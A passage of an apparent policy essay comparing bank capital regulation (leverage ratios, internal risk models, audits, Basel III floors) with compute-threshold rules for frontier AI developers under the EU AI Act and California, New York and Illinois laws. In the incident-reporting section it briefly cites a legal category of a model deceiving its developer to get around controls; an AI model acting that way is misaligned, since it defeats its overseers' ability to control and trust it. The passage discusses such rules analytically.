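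They found a larger effect in US stock prices from 1932 to 2003. The 1 per cent of stocks with the lowest volatility over five years were on average 85 per cent more volatile over the next five. Chance errors in their simple model would produce an increase of only about a third. Some of these companies had therefore probably become riskier, or had always been exposed to rare shocks that did not occur in the first five years.

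Five years of daily returns give a bank 1,260 observations, which almost removes the problem if returns follow a bell curve. But when Maymin and Maymin simulated returns with tails as fat as those of the US stock market, a few securities again looked about 20 per cent less volatile than they were. If many banks use the same price history, they will also favour the same few securities and may all have to sell at the same time.

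Maymin and Maymin conclude that any objective rule for measuring risk makes banks riskier than they would be without it, and suggest considering whether to abolish both capital regulation and deposit insurance. The selection effect does not support such a broad claim. It means that a bank may need more capital than a model-based rule requires, but even a requirement a quarter too low makes the owners bear losses they could otherwise leave to depositors or the insurer. Maymin and Maymin also do not measure how much risk unregulated banks would take. Banks can still shift risk under a flat rule, although it avoids the selection effect.

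### Which measures predicted failure in the 2008 crisis

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the case for simple rules to central bankers at Jackson Hole in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). According to the Bank's summary of the paper, they found that the leverage ratio and measures based on banks' stock-market value predicted which banks would fail better than risk-weighted ratios and models combining many indicators did.

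Aikman and colleagues extended this work's analysis of large international banks. Their sample has 116 banks from 25 countries, nearly all the banks outside China with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed. Few defaulted, because governments stepped in, so the count includes banks that needed exceptional support, such as guarantees or partial nationalisation.

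Aikman and colleagues found the threshold that best separated failed banks from survivors on each measure. The threshold for the leverage ratio was 4.15 per cent. About 74 per cent of the failed banks were below it, but so were 35 per cent of the survivors. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of about 40. A perfect measure would score 100 and a useless one zero. The scores below are rounded.

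| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 40 |
| Wholesale funding (borrowing from markets and institutions) | $264bn | $122bn | 40 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.92 | 14 |
| Liquid assets divided by total assets | 4% | 6% | 14 |

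The leverage ratio did much better than the risk-weighted ratio. The net stable funding ratio, which weights assets by how easily the bank could sell them and liabilities by how easily it could lose them, did worse than the simpler loan-to-deposit ratio. But the share of liquid assets, which is about as simple as a measure can be, tied for last place. The amount of wholesale funding also partly reflects a bank's size.

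These results do not test the estimation-error argument, because the risk-weighted ratios used Basel I's fixed weights rather than weights estimated from a short record of defaults. If the ratios predicted badly, either the weights were wrong or banks had found ways around them. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their failure data whether Basel II's more complex weights did better or worse in practice. The evidence against models estimated from little data comes from the simulations.

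### Decision trees

Since banks fail for different reasons, Aikman and colleagues also combined four measures in a decision tree of the kind that doctors use to assess patients with chest pain. The tree asks up to four questions in order:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1 per cent? If so, the bank gets a red flag.
2. Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets? If so, it gets a red flag.
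3. Is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, it gets a green flag.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, it gets a green flag, and otherwise a red one.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent and got a red flag at the first question. Its other measures looked good, so a regression that weighed all the measures together might have given a weaker warning. UBS later needed government support. Wachovia, a large American bank, passed the first two questions and got a green flag at the last. It failed, partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the questions covers.

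The tree gave red flags to 82 per cent of the banks that failed and 50 per cent of those that survived. It scores 32 by the method above, less than the leverage ratio alone. But it catches more failures than the ratio does, so a regulator who minds a missed failure much more than a false alarm might still prefer it.

Aikman and colleagues then compared algorithm-built trees with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They fitted both to a random 70 per cent of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. The regression did better when all four measures were used, and the trees tended to do better when wholesale funding was left out. Overall, the simpler trees did about as well as the regression. A tree is also easier to explain to a bank's managers, who can see exactly which answer led to the red flag.

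### When a predictor becomes a target

The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well because most regulators were not using it. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, thinks this is the main explanation for Haldane and Madouros's result. Banks adjust whatever measure the law limits until it looks acceptable, so the measure no longer distinguishes safe banks from dangerous ones. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

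Suppose two banks each have €8 of capital and the law requires 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. One makes €100 of company loans, which have a risk weight of 100 per cent. The other makes €200 of mortgages, weighted at 50 per cent. Both report a risk-weighted ratio of 8 per cent, but their leverage ratios are 8 and 4 per cent. If the mortgages turn out to be riskier than their weight implies, the second bank will be the weaker one, as its lower leverage ratio indicated.

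If the law instead required a leverage ratio of 8 per cent, both banks could hold only €100 of assets, and their leverage ratios would be identical. Their risk-weighted ratios would differ, at 8 per cent for the bank with company loans and 16 per cent for the bank with mortgages. De Gregorio expects that the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor under a leverage limit.

Evidence from the United States, where banks already faced a leverage limit before the crisis, partly supports this. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among the large American banks in their sample. Haldane and Madouros studied about 8,500 insured US banks, most of them much smaller, and De Gregorio notes that risk-weighted ratios did better than leverage ratios there. But US law limited both ratios, so Goodhart's law alone does not explain why the risk-weighted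 one did better. Risk weights may work better for small banks with ordinary loans. When Haldane and Madouros added other indicators that supervisors use to rate these banks, simple rules again did better than complex ones.

De Gregorio's explanation also does not fit the international data perfectly. The median failed bank had a tier 1 risk-weighted ratio of 7.89 per cent, well above the Basel I minimum of 4 per cent. Banks were therefore not bunched at the legal minimum, though they may have been managing the ratio to a higher level that investors and supervisors expected.

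Even if a leverage limit made the ratio a worse predictor of bank failures, it could still make banks safer. In the example, the limit forces the mortgage bank to halve its lending or double its capital. A regulator mainly wants fewer failures, and the ratio may stop predicting them because the limit has prevented some. The danger is that banks meet the limit while taking more risk in ways that the ratio does not measure.

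De Gregorio also doubts that regulators can learn which simple rules work, because major financial crises come once or twice a century and so give them little of the practice that teaches a dog to catch a frisbee. A leverage ratio does leave out real differences in risk, some of them easy to see. Aikman and colleagues point out that a mortgage for 95 per cent of a home's value is usually riskier than one for 25 per cent, even if nobody can calculate either risk precisely.

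For these reasons, few of the economists who favour simple measures want to rely on only one. Haldane and Madouros proposed putting the leverage ratio on an equal footing with risk-weighted ratios, and De Gregorio agreed. He added that supervisors should watch measures that the law does not limit. Aikman and colleagues expect banks to try to get around any rule, but think these attempts are easier to spot when the rules are simple.

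A later test supports using several measures. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, applied simple thresholds to the capital and liquidity ratios of large international banks in 2005 and 2006, separately and in combination. In a Bank of England blog summary, Buckmann and colleagues report that the results generally favour a small set of different requirements. If a bank adjusts one ratio to look safe, another may still reveal the risk. But the data again come from before the crisis, when regulators did not limit many of these ratios, so the test cannot show how well the combination would work if banks had to meet all of its requirements.

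## Audits, penalties and floors as remedies for under-reporting

A bank has a financial reason to report its risk honestly if it expects under-reporting to cost more than it saves. Let p be the chance that a supervisor detects the under-reporting and proves it, F the penalty, and S the saving. Honesty pays if:

p × F > S

In the earlier example of a bank with €50 million of safe company loans and €50 million of risky ones, the internal ratings-based (IRB) formula requires €5.78 million of capital, but only €3.92 million if the bank understates both probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) by a quarter. If each euro of capital costs the owners 10 cents a year more than a euro of deposits, under-reporting saves about €186,000 a year. If the supervisor has a 5 per cent chance each year of proving the under-reporting, a penalty of just over €3.7 million is enough to deter it.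 If the chance is 2 per cent, the penalty has to exceed €9.3 million, more than twice the €3.92 million of capital the under-reporting bank must hold.

The supervisor cannot collect more than the bank has, and the evidence of under-reporting is strongest after large losses, when the bank has the least left. If the supervisor can prove under-reporting only after a year in which the bank loses €3.5 million, the bank will have €0.42 million left. Even if the supervisor took all of it, such years would have to occur more than four times a decade for honest reporting to be more profitable than under-reporting. After a loss of €4 million, the bank would have no money left to pay a penalty.

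Under-reporting has drawbacks for a bank besides the penalty. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, points out that a bank needs time to convince its supervisor that a wrong model is reliable, and that the model may lead the bank into bad decisions. A demanding approval process can therefore deter some under-reporting even if no bank is ever fined.

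### Which banks to audit

Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, added audits to a model of bank capital and concluded that supervisors should concentrate audits on the banks that report the lowest risk. Those banks hold the least capital, and no bank gains by overstating its risk. The table shows the choices of a bank whose €100 million of loans are all risky, with a PD of 2 per cent. The last column assumes that a penalty would take all the bank's capital.

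| What the bank reports | Capital required (€ million) | Saving per year (€ million) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loans risky (the truth) | 9.19 | 0 | None |
| Half safe, half risky | 5.78 | 0.34 | 6% |
| All loans safe | 2.37 | 0.68 | 29% |

The largest understatements of risk need the most auditing to deter, because they save a bank the most capital and leave the regulator the least to confiscate. The German banks' largest shortfall was also on the loans they had reported as safest.

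Regulators can audit banks at random, because the chance of an audit affects what a bank reports. If an inspection always uncovers the truth, inspecting about one in 17 of the banks in the middle row each year would be enough to deter under-reporting. But as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, inspectors who are rewarded for finding violations would have little reason to keep inspecting once every bank reported honestly.

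Unannounced audits also help with the timing problem, because some will happen while a bank still has capital. *Bank Capital Regulation With Random Audits* (Bhattacharya, Plank and colleagues, 1998) studies rules under which a regulator checks the value of a bank's assets at random times and may close the bank or require it to replenish its capital. The aim is to remove the owners' incentive to gamble, which a fine after the bank has failed cannot do.

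What auditors look at affects where banks cheat. Colliard suggests that this could explain why German banks understated risk most on safe loans and US banks on risky ones. If supervisors react mainly to large errors in the reported probability of default, banks will prefer to cheat on safe loans, where a small error saves a lot of capital. If supervisors react to low risk weights, that advantage disappears. This is a conjecture, and neither the German nor the US study observed the audits.

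### Inspections without much of a penalty

European supervisors inspect banks' models and often find them deficient. Beyer and Kund collected confidential records of inspections between 2014 and 2020 for *Severity over quantity*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper. In 267 cases, the supervisor imposed a "limitation", which raises the bank's risk-weighted assets until it has fixed the model. The extra capital came to double-digit billions of euros. Over the same years, the ECB's fines and other sanctions totalled €44.3 million.

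Beyer and Kund illustrate a limitation with two banks that make the same best estimate of a borrower's PD. Bank A adds a margin for flaws in its data and method, while bank B does not. Inspectors then raise bank B's figure to match bank A's. Bank B now has the requirement it should have had all along, but it keeps what it saved before the inspection. On its own, a limitation therefore adds almost nothing to F, however large the sum involved. It still has some deterrent effect, because repairing a model is expensive and a bank may fear closer scrutiny later.

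A bank also has some control over p. Inspections usually follow a bank's request to approve a new model or a material change to an old one, so a bank whose old model understates its risk may prefer not to change it. The ECB partly addressed this with a review of existing models, launched in 2016.

Inspectors grade each flaw from F1, the mildest, to F4. Across 50 banks, only the number of F4 findings predicted the size of the limitations. The serious flaws tended to involve how banks handled the data behind their models. A bank can keep poor records without meaning to save capital, and Beyer and Kund cite other supervisory data suggesting that a sizeable share of models do not underestimate risk, so these findings do not show that the banks were cheating. They also found larger limitations at banks with more capital to spare. One explanation they offer is that some of these banks looked well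 capitalised only because their models understated risk.

Limitations are easier to justify than a large fine for dishonesty, because inspectors need to show only that a bank's estimate is too low, not that the bank knew it was.

### Penalising bad results instead of lies

A regulator can penalize a bank without proving dishonesty by basing the penalty on outcomes. Under the rules on trading risk, a bank must already hold more capital if its losses exceed its own forecast too often. Colliard works out how much this approach could achieve if regulators extended it to other risks.

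In a simplified version of his model, losses each year are either low or high. An optimistic model gives a 95 per cent chance of low losses and a conservative one gives 70 per cent. Each bank knows which model is right for its loans, but the regulator does not. Safe banks will use the model-based rule only if they expect to earn at least €9.5 million, and risky banks only if they expect at least €8 million.

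The regulator can separate safe banks from risky ones by tying what a bank keeps to the model it reports. A bank that reports the conservative model keeps €8 million whatever its losses, while one that reports the optimistic model keeps €10 million if losses are low and nothing if they are high. A safe bank expects to keep €9.5 million under the optimistic model, so it reports that one. A risky bank would expect only €7 million, so it reports the conservative model. Both banks therefore report truthfully without the regulator investigating either.

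The scheme depends on the models making different predictions about events that happen reasonably often. If the conservative model gave a 90 per cent chance of low losses, a risky bank could expect €9 million from reporting the optimistic model. It would do so unless getting the false report approved cost more than €1 million. The scheme also takes a year's profit from some honest but unlucky banks. Good years compensate them on average, but a regulator might struggle to defend this in public.

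Penalties for under-reporting trading risk have had mixed results. Colliard cites research showing that banks overstated their trading risk before the 2008 crisis, possibly to avoid the penalty. But Begley and colleagues found that, under the same penalty, banks short of capital under-reported it. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) treats capital requirements and penalties for trading risk as a joint decision, which makes sense because a bank's capital limits the penalty it can pay.

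Loan models are harder to check because they may agree about ordinary years and differ only about disasters. Suppose two models give identical chances for every loss up to 5 per cent of a bank's loans, and the bank reports the more optimistic one and holds capital of 4 per cent. If we ignore its income, the bank will fail before its losses are large enough to show which model was right. Colliard gives the example of Dexia, which reported good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation.

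Regulators could raise every bank's capital above 5 per cent, so that a bank that had under-reported its risk could still pay a penalty when this was discovered, but safe banks would then hold more capital than they need. Regulators could instead reward banks for admitting to high risk, at a cost to the public. In Colliard's model, the best result comes from a selective bail-out, in which the shareholders of a failed bank receive something if it had reported high risk and nothing if it had reported low risk. It seems hard to believe that a government would do this in the middle of a crisis, rescuing some shareholders and wiping out others because of old risk reports, and the incentive disappears if banks don't believe it.

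If regulators cannot impose a penalty, they can only make capital requirements depend less on what the bank reports. For example, a safe loan should need €2.37 of capital per €100 and a risky one €9.19. If each euro of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year, calling the risky loan safe saves it 68 cents a year. If getting the false estimate past the supervisor costs only 30 cents a year, the two requirements can differ by no more than €3 before the bank gains by misreporting. They might be €4.30 and €7.30, which is too much for the safe loan and too little for the risky one. As the cost of cheating falls, the best rule moves towards a single requirement for both loans.

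Feess and Hege (2004), in *The Basel II Accord*, study the extreme case, in which IRB banks can misreport without consequences. If these banks gain little from taking risks, the regulator can still safely give them lower capital requirements than other banks. As the gain from risk-taking grows, the regulator has to raise their requirements, and uniform rules like Basel I's may become better if banks have relatively high capital. Feess and Hege also warn that widespread adoption of internal models would not be a sign of success, since banks might adopt them to exploit them.

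### When closer monitoring makes banks know less

The remedies so far assume that the bank already knows its risk. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) study a bank that must decide how much to find out about its risk. They find that a regulator may not want to see everything, even when monitoring is free.

In their example, a bank owes $1 and has $1 in cash and some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that returns $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations:

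| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Value of the bank's other assets | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Project's average profit | −$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.60 |
| Owners' average gain | −$0.17 | $0.22 | −$0.08 | $0.60 |

In situation 2, the project loses money on average, but the owners still gain because lenders bear $0.70 of the loss if it fails. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in situation 4, but the owners also want to invest in situation 2.

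The bank can build a detailed model that identifies which situation it is in, or a crude one that shows only whether it is in situation 1. If the regulator sees every model, the detailed one restricts the bank to investing in situation 4, and the owners gain $0.15 on average. If the bank has only the crude model, the regulator permits investment in situations 2, 3 and 4, because the project is profitable on average across them. The owners then gain $0.185 on average, so the bank builds only the crude model and invests even in situation 3, where investing is bad for everyone.

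If the regulator does not monitor, the bank builds both models, shows the regulator the crude one, and uses the detailed one to avoid situation 3. The project's average profit is then $0.10, compared with $0.05 under full monitoring. Under partial monitoring, the bank will keep building the detailed model as long as the chance that the regulator sees it is no more than about 36 per cent. At that level, the average profit is nearly $0.12, higher than with either full monitoring or none.

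If the bank has more capital and owes only $0.80, its owners bear more of the loss from investing in situation 3. The bank then builds the detailed model even under full monitoring and invests only in situation 4, for an average profit of $0.15. In the general version of the model, full monitoring is best if the bank's private benefit from information is either high enough that it will investigate anyway or so low that a hands-off regulator would learn very little.

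Leitner and Yilmaz do not test their argument on real banks, and a bank may need good estimates to price its loans whatever the regulator does. They also consider only banks that hide models, and falsifying estimates is a different problem. Still, the argument gives supervisors a reason to doubt that more disclosure always makes them better informed.

### How a floor can help, and how it can misfire

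Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, argues that supervisors who are poor at detecting or punishing dishonesty may need a leverage ratio to get honest reports from banks. The ratio reduces what owners gain from being able to walk away from large losses, and it leaves the bank with more wealth for a supervisor to take as a penalty.

A minimum leverage ratio can make a model-based rule easier to enforce because it reduces what a bank saves by under-reporting risk and gives the bank more to lose if caught. Without a minimum, a bank with €100 million of risky loans that reports them all as safe needs €2.37 million of capital instead of €9.19 million, and deterring this takes a 29 per cent chance of detection. With a minimum of 3 per cent, the bank must hold at least €3 million, and a 21 per cent chance is enough. At 5 per cent, the necessary chance falls to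 about 8 per cent.

Colliard disagrees with Blum about how useful this is. In Blum's model there are only two kinds of bank, so raising the requirement for the safe kind is the same as making capital less sensitive to the report. With many kinds of bank, a floor affects them differently:

- The safest banks report honestly, because a lower estimate saves them nothing, but they have to hold too much capital.
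- Banks in the middle still understate their risk, though only until they reach the floor.
- The riskiest banks understate their risk as before, because their reports leave them above the floor.

If most banks are safe, the cost of overcharging them can exceed the benefit of restraining the middle group.

The floor can also make the riskiest banks report less honestly. It requires safe banks to hold more capital per loan, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Higher rates make each extra loan more profitable, so the risky banks report lower risk in order to lend more. In Colliard's simulation, a 5 per cent leverage ratio raises the loan rate from 8.5 to 8.8 per cent, and the banks above the floor hold slightly less capital than before.

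The rise in interest rates is small in a model that fixes each bank's capital. A safe bank that can raise more capital from its owners need not lend less. Colliard shows that the model can be extended to let banks raise capital at a cost. If that cost is low, interest rates should rise less.

There is some evidence that banks adjust their figures when rules tighten. Colliard cites a 2013 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that US banks servicing mortgages responded to the announcement of Basel III by manipulating inputs to their capital calculations. Honest modelling errors should not change because a new rule has been announced.

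Colliard ranks floors below every other remedy in his model, including penalties and a gentler slope. But he accepts that a leverage ratio may be a reasonable response to honest mistakes, and Aikman and colleagues' simulations worked best with a floor under the estimates. Colliard's ranking also assumes that the regulator knows how likely each type of bank is and can design requirements around that. A floor requires much less of the regulator, which is a considerable advantage if supervisors have little information.

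### When the regulator has only a rough idea of the risk

Ahnert, Chapman and Wilkins (2018), in *Should Bank Capital Regulation Be Risk Sensitive?*, a Bank of Canada paper, show that a flatter rule is not always better when the regulator knows less.

In one model, banks differ in how much they would recover from a failed project. Holding capital means a bank's owner has enough at stake to manage risks properly, and a high requirement keeps low-quality banks out. Requirements should follow quality closely if the regulator observes it perfectly. A leverage ratio still encourages careful management when the regulator knows nothing about quality, but it lets in either all banks or none.

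Between these extremes, the regulator receives a signal that is sometimes wrong. As an illustration, suppose a low-quality bank stays out only if it expects to need at least €70 of capital per €100, and a good bank ideally needs €10.

| Chance that the signal is right | Capital after a good signal | Capital after a bad signal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €10 | €70 | €60 |
| 80% | €10 | €85 | €75 |
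| 67% | €10 | €100 | €90 |
| 60% | €25 | €100 | €75 |

As the signal becomes less reliable, a low-quality bank is more likely to pass for a good one, so the regulator has to threaten it with a higher requirement if its signal is bad. This widens the gap between the requirements for banks with bad and good signals. Once the requirement for a bad signal reaches its maximum of 100 per cent, the regulator has to raise the requirement for a good signal instead, which narrows the gap.

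The signal in this model is the regulator's own, and the bank cannot influence it. The result therefore supports a detailed table of risk weights more than it supports using banks' own estimates. Random errors in a signal can justify a bigger gap between requirements, but if the bank chooses the signal, a bigger gap gives it more reason to lie.

### Basel III's two backstops

Basel III, the Basel Committee's response to the 2008 crisis, kept internal models but added two limits. One is a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. The other is an output floor, which keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the amount calculated under the standardised approach. A bank needs enough capital to meet the requirement based on its models as well as both limits.

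Suppose again that a bank has €50 million of safe company loans and €50 million of risky ones, and that the standardised approach gives all the loans a risk weight of 100 per cent. Ignoring differences between types of capital, the standardised requirement is €8 million, so the output floor is €5.80 million. This is almost the same as the IRB requirement with accurate estimates, so the floor removes the whole saving the bank would make by understating PDs and LGDs. The leverage ratio requires only €3 million, so it has no effect.

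The leverage ratio matters more for a bank with many low-weight assets. Suppose another bank has €80 million of government bonds with a weight of zero and €20 million of the same mix of company loans. Its models and the output floor each require about €1.16 million of capital, so the 3 per cent leverage ratio sets its requirement at €3 million. Under these rules, the leverage ratio requires more capital than the output floor whenever a bank's average standardised weight is below about 52 per cent.

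Each limit encourages a different kind of risk shifting. The bank with government bonds can sell some of them and increase its company loans from €20 million to almost €52 million without needing more capital. Bankers use this as an argument against the leverage ratio. A Cato Institute blog post replies that bankers dislike the ratio because it is harder to game than risk-weighted rules.

Under the output floor, banks shift to riskier assets within the same class. A bank with €100 million of safe company loans needs €2.37 million of capital under its models, but the floor raises this to €5.80 million. The bank can then replace half of its safe loans with risky ones without increasing its capital requirement. Beyond that point, the models require more capital than the floor, so having both rules limits the shift.

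The floor does little about under-reporting by banks with risky loans. A bank with only risky loans should hold €9.19 million. If it understates both probability of default and loss given default by a quarter, its requirement falls to €6.34 million, which is still above the floor. Colliard argues that a floor will miss such banks.

A column on the economics site VoxEU proposed using the leverage ratio only as a monitoring tool, to help regulators and investors spot emerging risks. That would reduce the problem of Goodhart's law but lose the benefit Blum describes, because a ratio that banks don't have to meet would not force a dishonest bank to put more capital at risk.

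### The United States, the EU and the UK

On 19 March 2026, the US banking agencies proposed stricter limits on internal models for loans than Basel III sets. Under the plan, banks could not use internal models for credit risk or operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and computer failures), but they could still use them for market risk, with no output floor.

The division makes sense under the honest-reporting condition, because supervisors can check forecasts of trading losses much sooner than they can check probabilities of default (PDs). But without a floor, regulators must rely on the penalty for bad forecasts, which did not stop weakly capitalised banks from under-reporting in the past.

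For loans, dropping the models may affect under-reporting less than it seems. The Collins amendment, part of a 2010 law, already stops large US banks from using models to get below the standardised requirement set by the regulator's table, which works like an output floor of 100 per cent. A bank's credit model can still raise its requirement, so the main loss from dropping the models would be in cases where they give a higher estimate of risk than the table does.

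The EU and the UK are keeping credit models and relying on the output floor. The EU introduced its floor at 50 per cent in January 2025 and is due to raise it to 72.5 per cent in 2030. The UK is due to introduce its floor in January 2027 and reach the same level in 2030. The slow start matters because a low floor can leave a bank with most of the gain from under-reporting. At 50 per cent, the floor for the bank with half safe and half risky loans is €4 million. If that bank understated PD and LGD by a quarter, it would still keep €1.78 million of its €1.86 million capital saving.

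### A model that the supervisor runs

A regulator can also build a detailed model and run it itself. The Federal Reserve does this in its stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and helps to set the bank's capital requirement. Because the Federal Reserve chooses the model, a bank cannot lower its requirement by choosing a more favourable one.

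The bank still supplies much of the information. Leitner and Yilmaz note that stress tests have used banks' internal credit ratings to project losses on loans to companies without publicly traded shares, and banks' own models to estimate losses on trading positions. For those assets, a bank's under-reporting can carry over into the supervisor's estimates.

How much of the model to publish is disputed. Suppose the supervisor's model projects losses of 6 per cent on all hotel loans, when loans to resort hotels would really lose 10 per cent and loans to other hotels 4 per cent. A bank that can read the model will see that it can make resort loans, at higher interest, without needing more capital than other hotel loans require. Many banks could see this and end up with the same risk. Keeping the model secret makes the error harder for banks to exploit, but also harder for them and outside researchers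 to point out. Banks may also struggle to plan for requirements they can't predict.

On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes intended to make the stress test more transparent and publicly accountable, and to make the resulting capital requirements less volatile. These aims can conflict with preventing risk shifting. Once banks can see where a model is too lenient, the supervisor needs to correct it quickly, but frequent corrections make capital requirements more volatile.

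## Coarse rules for AI developers

The EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois set coarse rules for companies that develop frontier AI. All four laws use a compute threshold to decide which companies have duties. This threshold is like the test that US bank regulators use to decide which banks must apply the advanced approach. The regulators separately set the leverage ratio, a flat capital requirement that a bank has to meet. If the leverage ratio has an AI counterpart, it is among the duties that the laws attach to the compute threshold.

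### Who the laws cover

The EU AI Act imposes extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, and the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

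An easily obtained number settles most cases, but the presumption it creates can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must reject the argument if the developer cannot substantiate it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

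The state laws use a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same two tests. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one template.

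Revenue is easy to check against a company's accounts but only loosely related to danger. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained a model with 10^27 operations would be exempt from the main duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

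### What a covered developer must do

The central duty in the state laws is to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a standard that each developer calibrates for itself. Other duties leave developers much less discretion, and the table lists the main ones. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) give the New York start date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, and that the act's yearly independent audits go beyond what the other two states require. The remaining Illinois details come from the engrossed bill, which predates final passage.

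| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
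| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Like a flat 10 per cent capital requirement, a reporting deadline does not depend on what the developer thinks of its own risk. A regulator can prove that a report was late by comparing the date it was due with the date it arrived. It is much harder to find out that there was an incident to report, since many incidents would happen inside the company.

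The definition of an incident also leaves room for judgement. One kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to see the evidence. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so putting off a formal conclusion doesn't postpone the deadline.

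A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. If the state has a 10 per cent chance of discovering and proving that a developer hid an incident, the penalty deters the developer only when hiding the incident would save it less than $100,000. Avoiding a delayed product or a week of bad publicity could easily be worth more.

Only officials can enforce these penalties. In all three states the public can report incidents, but New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations. California lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The neighbours and competitors that Glaeser and Shleifer describe could report a suspected violation, but an attorney general would still have to decide to pursue it.

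New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. An official can check this in minutes, and the Illinois bill requires the state to publish a list of the companies that have filed, so rivals and journalists can check too. This duty is the easiest to verify here but has the least to do with risk, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and filing it doesn't make a model safer. An independent audit is more relevant to risk, but the fixed rule requires only that an audit take place each year. The auditor mostly checks whether the developer has followed a framework it wrote itself.

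None of the four laws caps the compute a developer may use for training. A cap would be the closest counterpart to Glaeser and Shleifer's ban. It would stop valuable training runs along with dangerous ones, so the case for it depends on whether unrestrained training above the cap would do more harm than good. A cap would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide a large run than a filing requirement does.

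### Checking compute from outside

Training compute is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 such chips for 100 days.

Whoever sells or rents out 29,000 chips will have records of it. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, together they draw about 43 megawatts, which the electricity supplier will notice. An outsider with this information can rule out small companies without seeing their files, because a company with 2,000 chips would need almost four years to reach 10^26 operations.

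For a large company, the same information shows only that it could have passed the threshold. With 200,000 chips, it could do so in about two weeks, but an inspector couldn't tell from purchase records which chips trained a model and which answered customers' questions. A developer could also split a run across ten sites, each with 2,900 chips drawing a little over 4 megawatts. The total counted under the law would be the same, but an inspector would have to connect the ten sites to find the run. The useful speed of the chips is also uncertain. At 3 × 10^14 operations a second each, 29,000 chips would perform only about 7.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is below the threshold.

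An error of that size doesn't matter for a model trained with five times the threshold amount of compute, but it does for a model near the threshold. Whether such a model exceeds the threshold also depends on how training compute is defined. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute spent on generating artificial training data, repeating part of a run after a crash, or unsuccessful experiments. If a model keeps learning after its release, it is unclear when training ends.

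Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate data. The state laws expressly count reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. If generating data also counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law applies. Measuring the developer's electricity use cannot settle whether it counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with investigations that are expensive for both sides and make nobody safer. This is a reasonable worry about borderline models, but much less of one for the largest models.

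Even so, compute is much easier to check than a probability of default. An investigator with access to a developer's computing records could reconstruct the total within weeks, while a supervisor may wait years for enough defaults to judge a bank's estimate.

### How the threshold loses its meaning

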